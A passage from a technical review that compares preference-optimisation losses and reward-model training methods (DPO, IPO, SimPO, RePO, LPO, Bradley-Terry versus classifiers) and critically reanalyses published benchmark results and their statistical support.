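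They then trained on the original human labels and prompted PaLM 2, a language model, to judge 2,000 summaries against those of the starting model. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1 and reached similar peaks, so the split between 1 and 10 didn't reappear. In head-to-head comparisons at β = 0.1, the losses also performed about equally. That is a weak test of whether the shape of the loss matters, because all six losses are almost straight lines as long as βρ stays near zero. Their gradients then differ mainly by a constant factor, which the optimiser in these runs largely cancels.

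### Tuned comparisons on chat benchmarks

If the best β depends on the loss, a comparison at one shared β can favour either loss. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, and repeated the chat tests with a Mistral model. After tuning, every method, including IPO and SimPO (which drops the reference model), did about as well as DPO or worse, and advantages reported in earlier papers often disappeared. The remaining differences appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and were mainly between methods whose loss depends on the gap between two responses and methods whose loss scores each response separately.

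Wu and colleagues report an advantage for RePO, their hinge loss with a margin. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses and a correction offsets its bias toward long ones. The two Llama columns differ in the reward model that ranked the training responses.

| Method | Comparison loss | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, second version | Gemma 2 9B |
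|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | 40.2% | 20.3% | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| IPO | squared | 35.9% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 62.6% |
| SLiC-HF | hinge, plus imitation of winners | 26.9% | 24.1% | 33.9% | 65.1% |
| SimPO | logistic with margin | 43.8% | 30.2% | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| RePO | hinge with margin | 46.7% | 30.4% | 57.7% | 73.6% |

DPO and IPO compute the gap in the same way, so the first two rows differ almost only in the loss. DPO's logistic loss leads by 4 to 8 points on three models and trails by 2 on Mistral. Because the order changes with the base model, it is hard to attribute to the loss alone.

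RePO beats SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The table has no standard errors, but Alfano and colleagues report standard errors of 1.6 to 1.7 points for raw win rates on AlpacaEval, so the smaller leads could be noise. The mathematics also suggests a close result, since RePO's hinge loss is the limit of SimPO's loss as β grows. When Wu and colleagues raised SimPO's β from 1 to 10 with the margin fixed, its performance rose towards RePO's.

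Another of their experiments kept DPO's reference model and changed only the loss, which shows more about where the gain comes from. With the hinge, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma. A loss that is logistic up to the margin γ and flat beyond it gave 50.8% and 71.8%. Both losses stop training on a pair once its gap passes γ. A reward model picked the winners in both set-ups, so each pair has a single label, and the ordinary logistic loss would keep widening its gap indefinitely. The improvement therefore seems to come from limiting over-optimisation rather than from recovering the signs of preferences more accurately.

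The margin sweep supports the same conclusion. As Wu and colleagues raised γ from 0 to 1, the average gap on the training pairs kept growing, while the win rate rose and then fell. At γ = 0 the loss is the uncalibrated max(0, −t). The poor result there is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it. With one label per pair, this loss reaches zero as soon as the winner's score equals the loser's, and that alone would keep the gaps small. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed, perhaps because large updates help a barely trained model more and harm it less.

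### Simulated robots with a known reward

Alfano and colleagues avoid judges by using MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the true reward is known. A four-legged robot that can already walk has to learn to walk without using one of its legs. An agent trained directly on this task earns a reward of 3,900, and the original walking agent earns 1,700. The methods learn from 1,280 comparisons between recorded runs of the two agents, with winners drawn from a Bradley-Terry model of the true rewards.

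In the clean dataset, every comparison has one run from each agent. The noisy datasets are the same except for random label flips. In the mixed-quality dataset, each run comes from a randomly chosen agent, so about half the comparisons are between two runs from the same agent. A reward difference of roughly 2,200 makes the sigmoid practically 1, so unless the simulated rater scales rewards down heavily, it prefers the better agent's run in nearly every clean comparison. The sign is then easy to get right, so the main difficulty is using it to produce good behaviour.

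The table shows the average reward of 25 trained agents for six of the eight existing methods, for a linear loss that the paper adds, and for plain imitation of the winning runs.

| Method | Comparison loss | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | squared | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| SimPO | logistic with margin | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
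| CPO | logistic, plus imitation | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| SLiC-HF | hinge, plus imitation | 3,255 | 2,478 | 2,329 | 1,135 |
| RRHF | max(0, −t), plus imitation | 2,789 | 2,245 | 1,730 | 330 |
| LPO | linear, plus imitation | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 1,569 |
| Imitation only | none | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |

DPO and IPO are again the closest to a controlled comparison, since both follow ten epochs of imitation with two epochs of preference training. On the first three datasets, they differ by at most about one and a half standard errors. With 30% flips, DPO leads by 386, or about two standard errors.

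After the near-tie on the first robot, the squared loss does better on the second, a one-legged hopper that starts from scratch. It scores 2,049 on clean data and 1,606 on mixed-quality data, compared with 1,796 and 458 for the logistic loss. (According to the paper's text, only SimPO clearly beats the weaker demonstrator on mixed-quality data, but IPO scores higher than SimPO in the table.) The difference is probably due to regularisation. Many mixed-quality comparisons are between runs of about the same quality, and the logistic loss pushes the gap between them wider without limit, while the squared loss has a fixed target.

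RRHF and SLiC-HF differ mainly in the position of the kink, which makes them useful to compare. RRHF's loss becomes flat when the winner's lead over the loser reaches zero, while SLiC-HF's becomes flat only when the lead reaches a set positive amount. SLiC-HF scores higher on all four datasets, as calibration theory would suggest, but each difference is only between one and two standard errors, and the imitation term in both methods can break ties by itself. Alfano and colleagues instead take the result as a reason to keep optimising after the winner has overtaken the loser. They support this with LPO, which replaces the hinge with a straight line that never becomes flat and scores higher than SLiC-HF.

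LPO's comparison term is the symmetric unhinged loss, so randomly flipping preference labels shouldn't change its minimiser. LPO still performs well with 10% of labels flipped, but at 30% it loses more than half its reward, which the population theory can't explain. At that noise level no existing method beats plain imitation, and SimPO does far worse than the agent it started from. It is hard to say whether SimPO's lack of an imitation term is the cause, because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of whether SimPO had an imitation phase beforehand.

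### Losses found by evolutionary search

Alfano and colleagues also ran their evolutionary search on this task, over losses that never increase with the gap. In each of 256 generations, they trained 256 agents with slightly different losses, measured how much true reward each agent earned, and moved the loss towards the more successful versions, training about 65,000 agents in total. The search had a large advantage over the methods in the table because it selected losses using the true reward, which an ordinary preference-learning method never has.

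The best loss found on data with 30% flips scored 3,417 on that data and 3,931 on clean data. Much of its gain over standard CPO, which scored 2,000 at 30% flips, doesn't require a new loss. When the search had to keep the logistic loss and could change only the other parts of the objective, it produced CPO with different weights on imitation and on the gap. One such version, selected at 10% flips, scored 3,279 at 30% flips. That is 138 less than the freely chosen loss, a difference of little more than one standard error. The shape of the loss mattered more on mixed-quality data, where the best learned loss scored 3,627 and the best logistic version 3,210.

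The learned losses have an unusual shape. An ordinary loss is steepest when the model favours the loser and flattens once it favours the winner. The loss selected for mixed-quality data is steep on both sides and gets steeper as the winner's lead grows. It is roughly

−(1.7d + 0.33d² + 0.36d³),

where d is the winner's log-probability minus the loser's. This function is strictly decreasing with a slope of −1.7 at zero, so it meets the conditions for recovering the sign on one pair, although its minimising gap is infinite.

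Alfano and colleagues describe the loss selected for 30% flips as practically flat when the loser is ahead and steeper as the winner pulls away. (The simplified formula in the appendix doesn't match this description, since it also rewards large leads for the loser.) If the tides pair starts with a negative gap, the 70% of labels that favour y₁ contribute almost no slope, and the 30% that favour y₂ push the gap further down. Gradient descent on this loss alone would therefore strengthen whatever preference the model already had. The objective also contains an imitation term, which raises the probability of the winners whatever the gap and presumably corrects this. Bounded losses have a milder form of the same weakness, which comes with their robustness to flips.

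These losses transferred poorly to language models. Those that kept the logistic loss performed about as well as CPO, and those with a learned shape did badly. Alfano and colleagues suspect overfitting to the robot task, where the dataset covers most of what the agent can do. A language model can write far more responses than any dataset covers, so a loss that keeps pushing harder can do more damage. The search had also shaped the loss only on the narrow range of log-probabilities in the robot data.

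The paper presents a hand-designed method as the successful transfer. It begins with imitation and gradually shifts to SimPO's loss. On AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, its best schedule won 35.4%, 39.4% and 41.6% of comparisons in three set-ups, compared with 30.7%, 37.9% and 32.8% for DPO. With win rates corrected for length, the differences from DPO were −1.9, +1.0 and +1.1 points. The training also differed. The new method trained on preferences throughout four epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO had three epochs of imitation and then one epoch of preference training at a rate 100 times lower. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the pairwise loss's shape.

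A smaller test from the same paper isolates the margin. With SimPO on a Gemma model, raising γ from 0 to 10 changed the win rate from 30.5% to 33.6% on one dataset and from 27.5% to 27.4% on the other. At γ = 10, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.99995 when the two responses have equal scores, so it is effectively a straight line over most of the range. Replacing the ordinary logistic curve with something close to LPO's loss therefore made little difference to the win rate.

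### Accuracy on the training set and on new pairs

Mohri and Zhong report the largest difference between losses in any of these experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF with a required margin of 1. To limit the model's capacity, they trained only small adapters, low-rank matrices added to the frozen weights. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy averaged over five runs was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with the squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. They present these results as confirmation that losses with heavier tails are more consistent.

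The paper calls this "final accuracy" and doesn't say which data it was measured on, whereas its UltraFeedback table specifies test splits. The figures almost certainly describe the training set. No model can reach 99.7% on new comparisons unless at least 99.7% of the labels agree with the majority. The estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are noisy may be too high, but even a tenth of that rate would make 99.7% impossible.

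If so, they show how quickly each loss fits its labels, including the wrong ones. With β = 1 and a margin of 1, the slope at a tie is 0.73 for the logistic loss and 12 for the cubic hinge, and all three losses used the same learning rate. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel a constant factor, but the cubic hinge also gives more weight to the worst mistakes. When the model favours the loser by 2, the slope is four times its value at a tie for the cubic hinge and 1.3 times for the logistic loss. In noisy data, when a good model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is often wrong. The logistic model at 71.6% could be better or worse than the others on new pairs.

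A second controlled test has a similar problem. Mohri and Zhong trained on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses to show that their adaptive, distance-based margin (SA-DPO) is more stable than DPO. The final training loss was 0.003 for SA-DPO and 0.17 for DPO. But standard DPO has no margin to relax, and adding one can only raise the loss at a given gap. SA-DPO reached the lower loss by producing a larger gap, about 6.3 compared with about 1.7 for DPO, even though the method is meant to avoid creating differences between synonyms.

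Their UltraFeedback experiment measures the sign on new pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 comparisons and split the test pairs at the median distance between the two responses. The hard subset is the 20% of pairs whose responses are most similar.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
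| Hard subset | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The standard deviation over five runs is at most half a point in the first two rows and up to 1.5 points in the third. In a second experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B and another dataset, SA-DPO had similar leads over DPO, 2.4 points on distinct pairs and 1.9 on similar ones. Of the language-model results here, these are the most directly relevant to the sign. But all three methods use the logistic loss, so the experiments test the margin. SimPO also drops the reference model.

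The gain of 11 points on the hard subset is hard to reconcile with the second row. If the hard subset is the most similar fifth of all test pairs, it makes up two fifths of the similar half, and DPO must score 80% on the rest of that half and SA-DPO only 76%. If it is a fifth of the similar half, the two methods score about 75% and 74% on the rest. On either reading, the adaptive margin raises accuracy on the closest pairs but does not raise it, and may lower it, on the moderately close ones. Yet the adaptive margin is smallest on the closest pairs, so SA-DPO's loss differs least from DPO's there. Any benefit on those pairs must come from what the model learns from other pairs or from other settings. Mohri and Zhong set β to 1 for SimPO and SA-DPO and chose SimPO's margin by a grid search, but they give no β for DPO.

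On 200 prompts, PairRM, a small model trained to compare responses, preferred SA-DPO's generated response to DPO's 58.5% of the time (117 wins, 95% interval about 52% to 65%). The result is unlikely to be chance, but it depends on a single automatic judge. It again concerns an adaptive margin on the logistic loss, so it is not evidence for the cubic hinge or for heavier tails.

### A comparison with separate reward models

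Nearly all of these language-model experiments train a policy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) instead trains separate reward models, either with the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons or with regression on numerical ratings. It uses two versions of the HelpSteer2 dataset, which contain the same responses but different kinds of annotation. Regression performed much better across many base models, although earlier work on models of about 70 billion parameters had found little difference.

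This experiment changes the labels as well as the loss. Ratings score each response separately, so two ratings also show how large the difference is, which a binary comparison can't. The comparison version also leaves out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart. The advantage may therefore come mostly from the richer labels rather than the shape of the loss. To separate the two, one could convert the ratings into binary comparisons and train with the squared and logistic losses on the same labels.

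## Experiments that replace the pairwise loss with an ordinary classifier

Regression on ratings avoids a pairwise loss but requires ratings. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) avoid the pairwise loss while still using binary comparisons. They train an ordinary classifier on single responses, each labelled a winner or a loser, and use the classifier's score as the reward.

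They prove that a neural network trained on embeddings with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward differences as the data grow, if the true reward is smooth enough. The proved rate is extremely slow. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers and moderate smoothness, halving the main term of the bound takes about 2²⁵¹ times as much data. They object to the Bradley-Terry loss because it is designed to estimate more than a user of the rewards needs, not because they think training with it is wrong.

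### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues ask for a reward model to be order consistent, meaning that whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, the model should score it higher. They reason that if the model only has to pick out the best response, any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward will do. That holds for best-of-N sampling, but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty.

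Nobody observes the true reward, so the paper measures how often the model ranks responses in the same order as annotators do. It assumes that an annotator picks the truly better response with probability ξ, which is at least 1/2 and rises with the difference in true reward. Both the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's model satisfy this assumption.

Their main proposition links agreement with annotators to agreement with the truth. It has two conditions.

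- The model disagrees with at most δε of annotations, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 3/20.
- Outside a fraction κ of cases, annotators are right with probability at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²).

The model then orders at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly. The proof uses Markov's inequality to show that if the average disagreement is δε, disagreement can reach ε in at most a fraction δ of cases. In the rest, the model nearly always agrees with annotators who are nearly always right.

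These conditions are demanding. With δ = ε = 0.1, the model must agree with 99% of annotations and annotators must usually be at least 94% accurate, yet the guarantee is only 50% minus κ. Even with the best choice of δ and ε, the model has to disagree with fewer than 1 in 64 annotations for the guarantee to exceed 50%. The cleanest labels in the paper's experiments are wrong 5% of the time.

A shorter argument gives a much better bound. Since annotators are right at least half the time, a model that orders a pair wrongly disagrees with at least half of the annotations on it. A model that disagrees with 1% of new annotations can therefore have at most 2% of pairs in the wrong order, whatever κ is. (The original proof multiplies by the annotators' accuracy twice, which is part of why its bound is so loose.)

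Neither bound is useful when 30% of labels are wrong. By the one-pair result, however, a model that fits the noisy labels as well as possible still orders the true rewards correctly, as long as annotators are right more than half the time on every pair.

### From comparisons to single responses

The Bradley-Terry loss uses the difference between two rewards, so its predictions for a pair are always opposites. If y₁ is the predicted winner, y₂ is the predicted loser. Sun and colleagues relax this constraint by using a single classifier that scores each response separately, and they expect it to learn from the data that the two predictions should be opposites.

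1. Split each comparison into two examples, the winner with label 1 and the loser with label 0. In this way 40,000 comparisons become 80,000 examples.
2. Train any off-the-shelf classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the single response.
3. Use the classifier's log-odds, s, as the reward.

If the classifier labels both responses correctly, it also orders the pair correctly. Its chance of misordering a pair is therefore at most the sum of its chances of mislabelling each response. (The paper writes this inequality for rates of agreement, where an upper bound gives no assurance. The version for errors is the useful one.)

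Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar bound for the losses themselves. With the logistic loss f, the classifier's loss on a comparison is f(s_w) + f(−s_l), where s_w and s_l are the scores of the winner and the loser. Adding the two logarithms gives

ln(1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l)) + e^(−s_w) + e^(s_l)).

Without the last two terms this would be the Bradley-Terry loss, so the classifier's loss is always larger, by an amount that depends on where the scores lie. When the winner scores 1 and the loser −1, the classifier's loss is 0.63 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.13. With scores of 5 and 3, the gap is the same and the Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.13, but the classifier's loss rises to 3.06 because the loser's score of 3 counts as a confident mistake.

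Lin's objection to upper bounds also applies here, so looking at the minimiser is safer. If a response wins a fraction p of its comparisons, its expected loss is the conditional risk with p in place of η, and the score that minimises it is ln(p/(1 − p)). An unrestricted classifier therefore ranks responses by their win rates.

### Random opponents and badly matched ones

Win rates rank responses in the order of their true rewards if every response faces opponents drawn from the same distribution. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising a response's true reward raises its chance of beating each possible opponent, so it also raises the average. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses a classifier's score to guide a search over chains of reasoning, gives this proof in an appendix, though its classifier learned to tell step-by-step answers from direct ones, which isn't quite the setting of the proof.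 Sun and colleagues prove only that the score is at least the true reward minus a constant, which doesn't guarantee the correct order.

The gaps between scores differ from the gaps between true rewards. For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and each faces opponents drawn evenly from the same three, where a match between identical responses counts as half a win. The win rates are 70%, 50% and 30%, which give scores of 0.87, 0 and −0.87. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the top score is only 1.59.

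When the Bradley-Terry model is false, the classifier can still get the sign of a preference wrong, even with random opponents. In the earlier example, A narrowly beats B, but B beats C 99% of the time. B has the best win rate, so the classifier ranks it first, as the logistic fit does.

When responses aren't paired at random, the classifier can fail even if the Bradley-Terry model is true. Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Raters compare A with B in 45% of comparisons, C with D in another 45%, and B with C in the remaining 10%.

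| Response | True reward | Win rate | Classifier's score | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 73% | 1.00 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 38% | −0.49 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 62% | 0.49 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 27% | −1.00 | 0 |

The classifier ranks C above B, although B would beat C 88% of the time. B loses mostly because it is usually compared with A, and C wins mostly because it is usually compared with D. The Bradley-Terry loss takes the opponent into account and recovers the rewards exactly, however rare the B–C comparisons are. The classifier ranks B above C only when B–C comparisons make up more than about 23% of the data. A developer could easily end up with too few comparisons of this kind by mostly comparing a new model's answers with each other and doing the same for an old model's.

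### More than 12,000 simulated runs

Sun and colleagues had a language model write 10 responses to each training prompt in Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, which have about 42,000 such prompts each. In the usual set-up, a response is compared with a random opponent from the other nine. They used six models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations by GPT-4.

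Open-source "golden" reward models supplied the true rewards. A simulated annotator picked the better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the difference in golden reward. Across six values of β from 0.5 to 10, the annotator's error rate fell from 38% to 5%. These labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the set-up, if anything, favours Bradley-Terry training.

The learned reward models were small and took fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B as input. The Bradley-Terry model was a three-layer network, and the classifier was either a similar network or LightGBM, a library for boosted decision trees. To evaluate a reward model, Sun and colleagues used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each of roughly 2,300 test prompts per dataset, then measured how much the selected responses improved the golden reward over the base model. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

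With 40,000 comparisons and β = 1, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry training. Their performance also fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but those runs all used β = 1, the third noisiest of the six settings, so they provide little evidence about clean labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the paper, reports that the classifiers also generally did better on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

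Part of this pattern makes sense, because a classifier that never sees the opponent discards information, and clean labels contain more of that information. With perfect annotators, a response that beats half of its possible opponents is equally likely to be labelled a winner or a loser, depending on which opponent is drawn. Averaged over all responses, the best such classifier could predict 75% of labels correctly, while a model that sees both responses could predict all of them. If 38% of labels flip at random, these maximum accuracies fall to 56% and 62%, so the classifier's disadvantage shrinks from 25 percentage points to 6.

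That explains why the classifier's disadvantage shrinks, but not why it takes the lead. With random opponents and unlimited data, both methods would give the same order within each prompt, so the lead must come from limited data, the network or the training settings. The Bradley-Terry network may have overfitted by memorising wrong labels, as the network trained with the logistic loss seemed to do in the handwritten-digit experiment. Sun and colleagues used one untuned configuration for each type of model throughout, so better regularisation might narrow the difference. It is also unclear how far results on fixed embeddings apply to reward models that fine-tune a whole language model.

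### Comparing answers to different prompts

Neither method requires the two responses to answer the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues also tried pairing responses across prompts. This improved the selected responses for all three types of reward model.

The proposed explanation is that cross-prompt pairs differ more in true reward, so annotators mislabel fewer of them. If rewards within a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, about 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If the prompts' average rewards also have a standard deviation of 1, about 72.5% of cross-prompt labels are correct.

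Two artificial set-ups support this. When each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on those pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. When each pair consisted of the best and worst of the ten, there was little need for cross-prompt pairs. Randomly chosen pairs had reward differences about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs.

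The simulated annotator has an advantage over people because a golden reward model scores every answer on one numerical scale. Labels may be much noisier when a person has to compare an explanation of the tides with a wedding speech, and the experiment doesn't test that.

### Classifiers in other experiments

Jung and colleagues trained policies directly with the classification loss, using DPO's scaled log-ratio as the score. This did worse than DPO. They then subtracted from each score a running midpoint between the average scores of winners and losers, which moves scores such as 5 and 3 towards 1 and −1. The shift clearly improved the method, which then beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

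They also describe a problem with collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-down ratings will be on coding prompts, and a classifier can lower its loss by learning that answers about code are bad. To correct for this, they weight the thumbs-down examples so that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down prompts have similar distributions. Paired data avoid the problem because every prompt contributes one winner and one loser.

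*AceMath* (2024), by contrast, reports slightly better results with Bradley-Terry training than with a classifier, for solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic checker marked correct or incorrect. The reward model had to choose one of eight solutions. At 72 billion parameters, a model trained with Bradley-Terry on all correct–incorrect pairs chose a correct solution for 69.5% of problems, compared with 68.7% for a cross-entropy classifier. At 7 billion, the classifier and a squared-error regression were each about half a point behind Bradley-Terry. These differences are small, but they fit the finding that Bradley-Terry training does better with clean labels. It may also help that subtracting one solution's score from another's cancels any part that reflects only the problem's difficulty, since that part doesn't help choose between solutions.

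### Combining comparisons with ratings

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons between responses that HelpSteer2 had already rated, and trained Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
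| Bradley-Terry with a margin set by preference strength | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by preference strength | 92.7% |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7% |
| One model that reads both responses and names the better | 90.0% |

With 2,985 test comparisons, the standard error is about half a point, so regression and weighted Bradley-Terry training are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Combining the two formats gave the best result, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights beyond the end of training raised it to 94.1%. The gain depended on the strength labels, since plain Bradley-Terry training from the same regression model reached 92.7%, slightly below that model's own score.

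The last row is mild evidence against scoring pairs jointly, at least with fewer than 7,000 training pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model in production whose reinforcement learning is guided by scores for single responses, learned with the Bradley-Terry loss. The developers use a joint classifier only as a second check when they evaluate the result.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both kinds of reward together, using one language model to compute the features of a response. One linear head turns these features into a single reward and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second linear head predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity and is trained with squared error. The total loss is the sum of the two, and the comparisons and ratings can come from different datasets.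 The table gives RewardBench averages for each head trained alone and jointly.

| Head | Base model | Comparisons and ratings | Alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Regression | Gemma 2B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Regression | Gemma 2B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 55.8% | 65.4% |
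| Regression | Mistral 7B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Regression | Mistral 7B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 66.0% | 79.9% |

The gains are large, but each head alone trains on one dataset and the joint model on two, so the table can't separate the effect of mixing losses from that of extra labels. More than half of the gain in the second row comes from the safety category, which rises from 66.2% to 81.1%. The same model scores 44.1% on the hard chat comparisons, which is worse than guessing. With Gemma 2B, the joint model's Bradley-Terry head beats the best competing method by 1.3 and 1.5 points.

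The theory offered for these gains is weaker than the experimental results. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average predicted rating is at least c times the Bradley-Terry reward minus a constant ε, and conclude that a high reward ensures good ratings. Since they assume bounded features, some such constant always exists, and as with the lower bound of Sun and colleagues, the bound doesn't determine the order of two responses. Zhang and colleagues also prove that joint training reduces the error of both heads in the limit of large samples, but they assume that one set of features is right for both tasks, in which case a second dataset would be expected to help.

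In their most quoted comparison, a 7-billion-parameter joint model scores 89.0% on RewardBench, against 88.8% for a 70-billion-parameter regression model trained on the same ratings. The smaller model includes a small extra network that learns how to weight the attributes, and it also had 40,000 comparisons that the larger one lacked.

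## Measurements of trained reward models: is the right sign enough?

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that gets every sign right is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

With reinforcement learning, the size of each reward gap matters as well as its sign, because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of y₁ over y₂ by e^(t/β), where t is the gap. The table gives this factor at β = 0.5 when each pair has the gap that minimises the loss.

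| Loss | Factor at η = 0.7 | Factor at η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5.4 | 81 |
| Squared | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Hinge | 7.4 | 7.4 |

All six signs are right, but the policies differ. If the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability, the policy produces the preferred one 84% and 99% of the time with the logistic reward, 69% and 83% with the squared reward, and 88% in both cases with the hinge reward. Changing β doesn't make the policies match. Lowering it to 0.24 for the squared loss raises the first factor to 5.4, the same as for the logistic loss, but raises the second only to 30, compared with 81 for the logistic loss.

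When β is small, even small reward gaps have a large effect on the policy. The main reinforcement-learning runs in *RewardBench 2* use β = 0.05, at which a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. For this reason, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors in combining raters' preferences can look minor in the reward but become large in the policy.

Accuracy gives only a rough idea of whether the gaps between scores are the right size. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) turned the scores of public reward models into probabilities that each of four responses is the best, then checked these against the right answers. Models with well-calibrated probabilities also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect.

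### Accuracy and later performance

Wen, Lou and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the proxy's accuracy and the share of the achievable gain in true reward that optimising the proxy produced.

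The Spearman (rank) correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm). Stand-ins with similar accuracy could still produce quite different gains. This design favours accuracy as a predictor because the reward models differed only in their label noise, whereas public reward models also differ in their base models, training prompts and losses.

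*RewardBench 2* covers more of that variety. On most of its prompts, a reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of the 50% it gives in a pairwise comparison. Across 113 reward models, the average score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks.

The PPO results were very different. The team trained 17 policies from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, using a different reward model for each policy.

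| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Different base model or different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

These scores give a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three flipped-label models. Within the first row it is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. So benchmark scores can identify bad reward models but can't rank decent ones for PPO. The three reward models built on a different language model had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results of the 17, but improved the PPO policy by at most 2.3 points.

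Newer studies also find weak correlations. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. Another reward model served as the true reward. The Spearman correlation between reward model accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

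*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets the particular user's wishes. Across six reward models, accuracy on these pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. These correlations, which the paper calls strong, are higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 of two earlier personal benchmarks, but well below the 0.89 or so that a rank correlation across six models needs to be significant at the 5% level. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are for each model's accuracy, not the correlation across models.

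### Small gaps slow down learning

Accuracy predicts PPO results poorly partly because the size of the reward gap affects how fast a policy learns. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. If training raises the log-odds of the better one by a small amount, the average reward rises by a quarter of that amount times the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0.01 has the right sign but gives the policy almost no gradient to learn from.

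Razin and colleagues extend this to whole language models using reward variance, the variance of the rewards for a policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn responses. They prove that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

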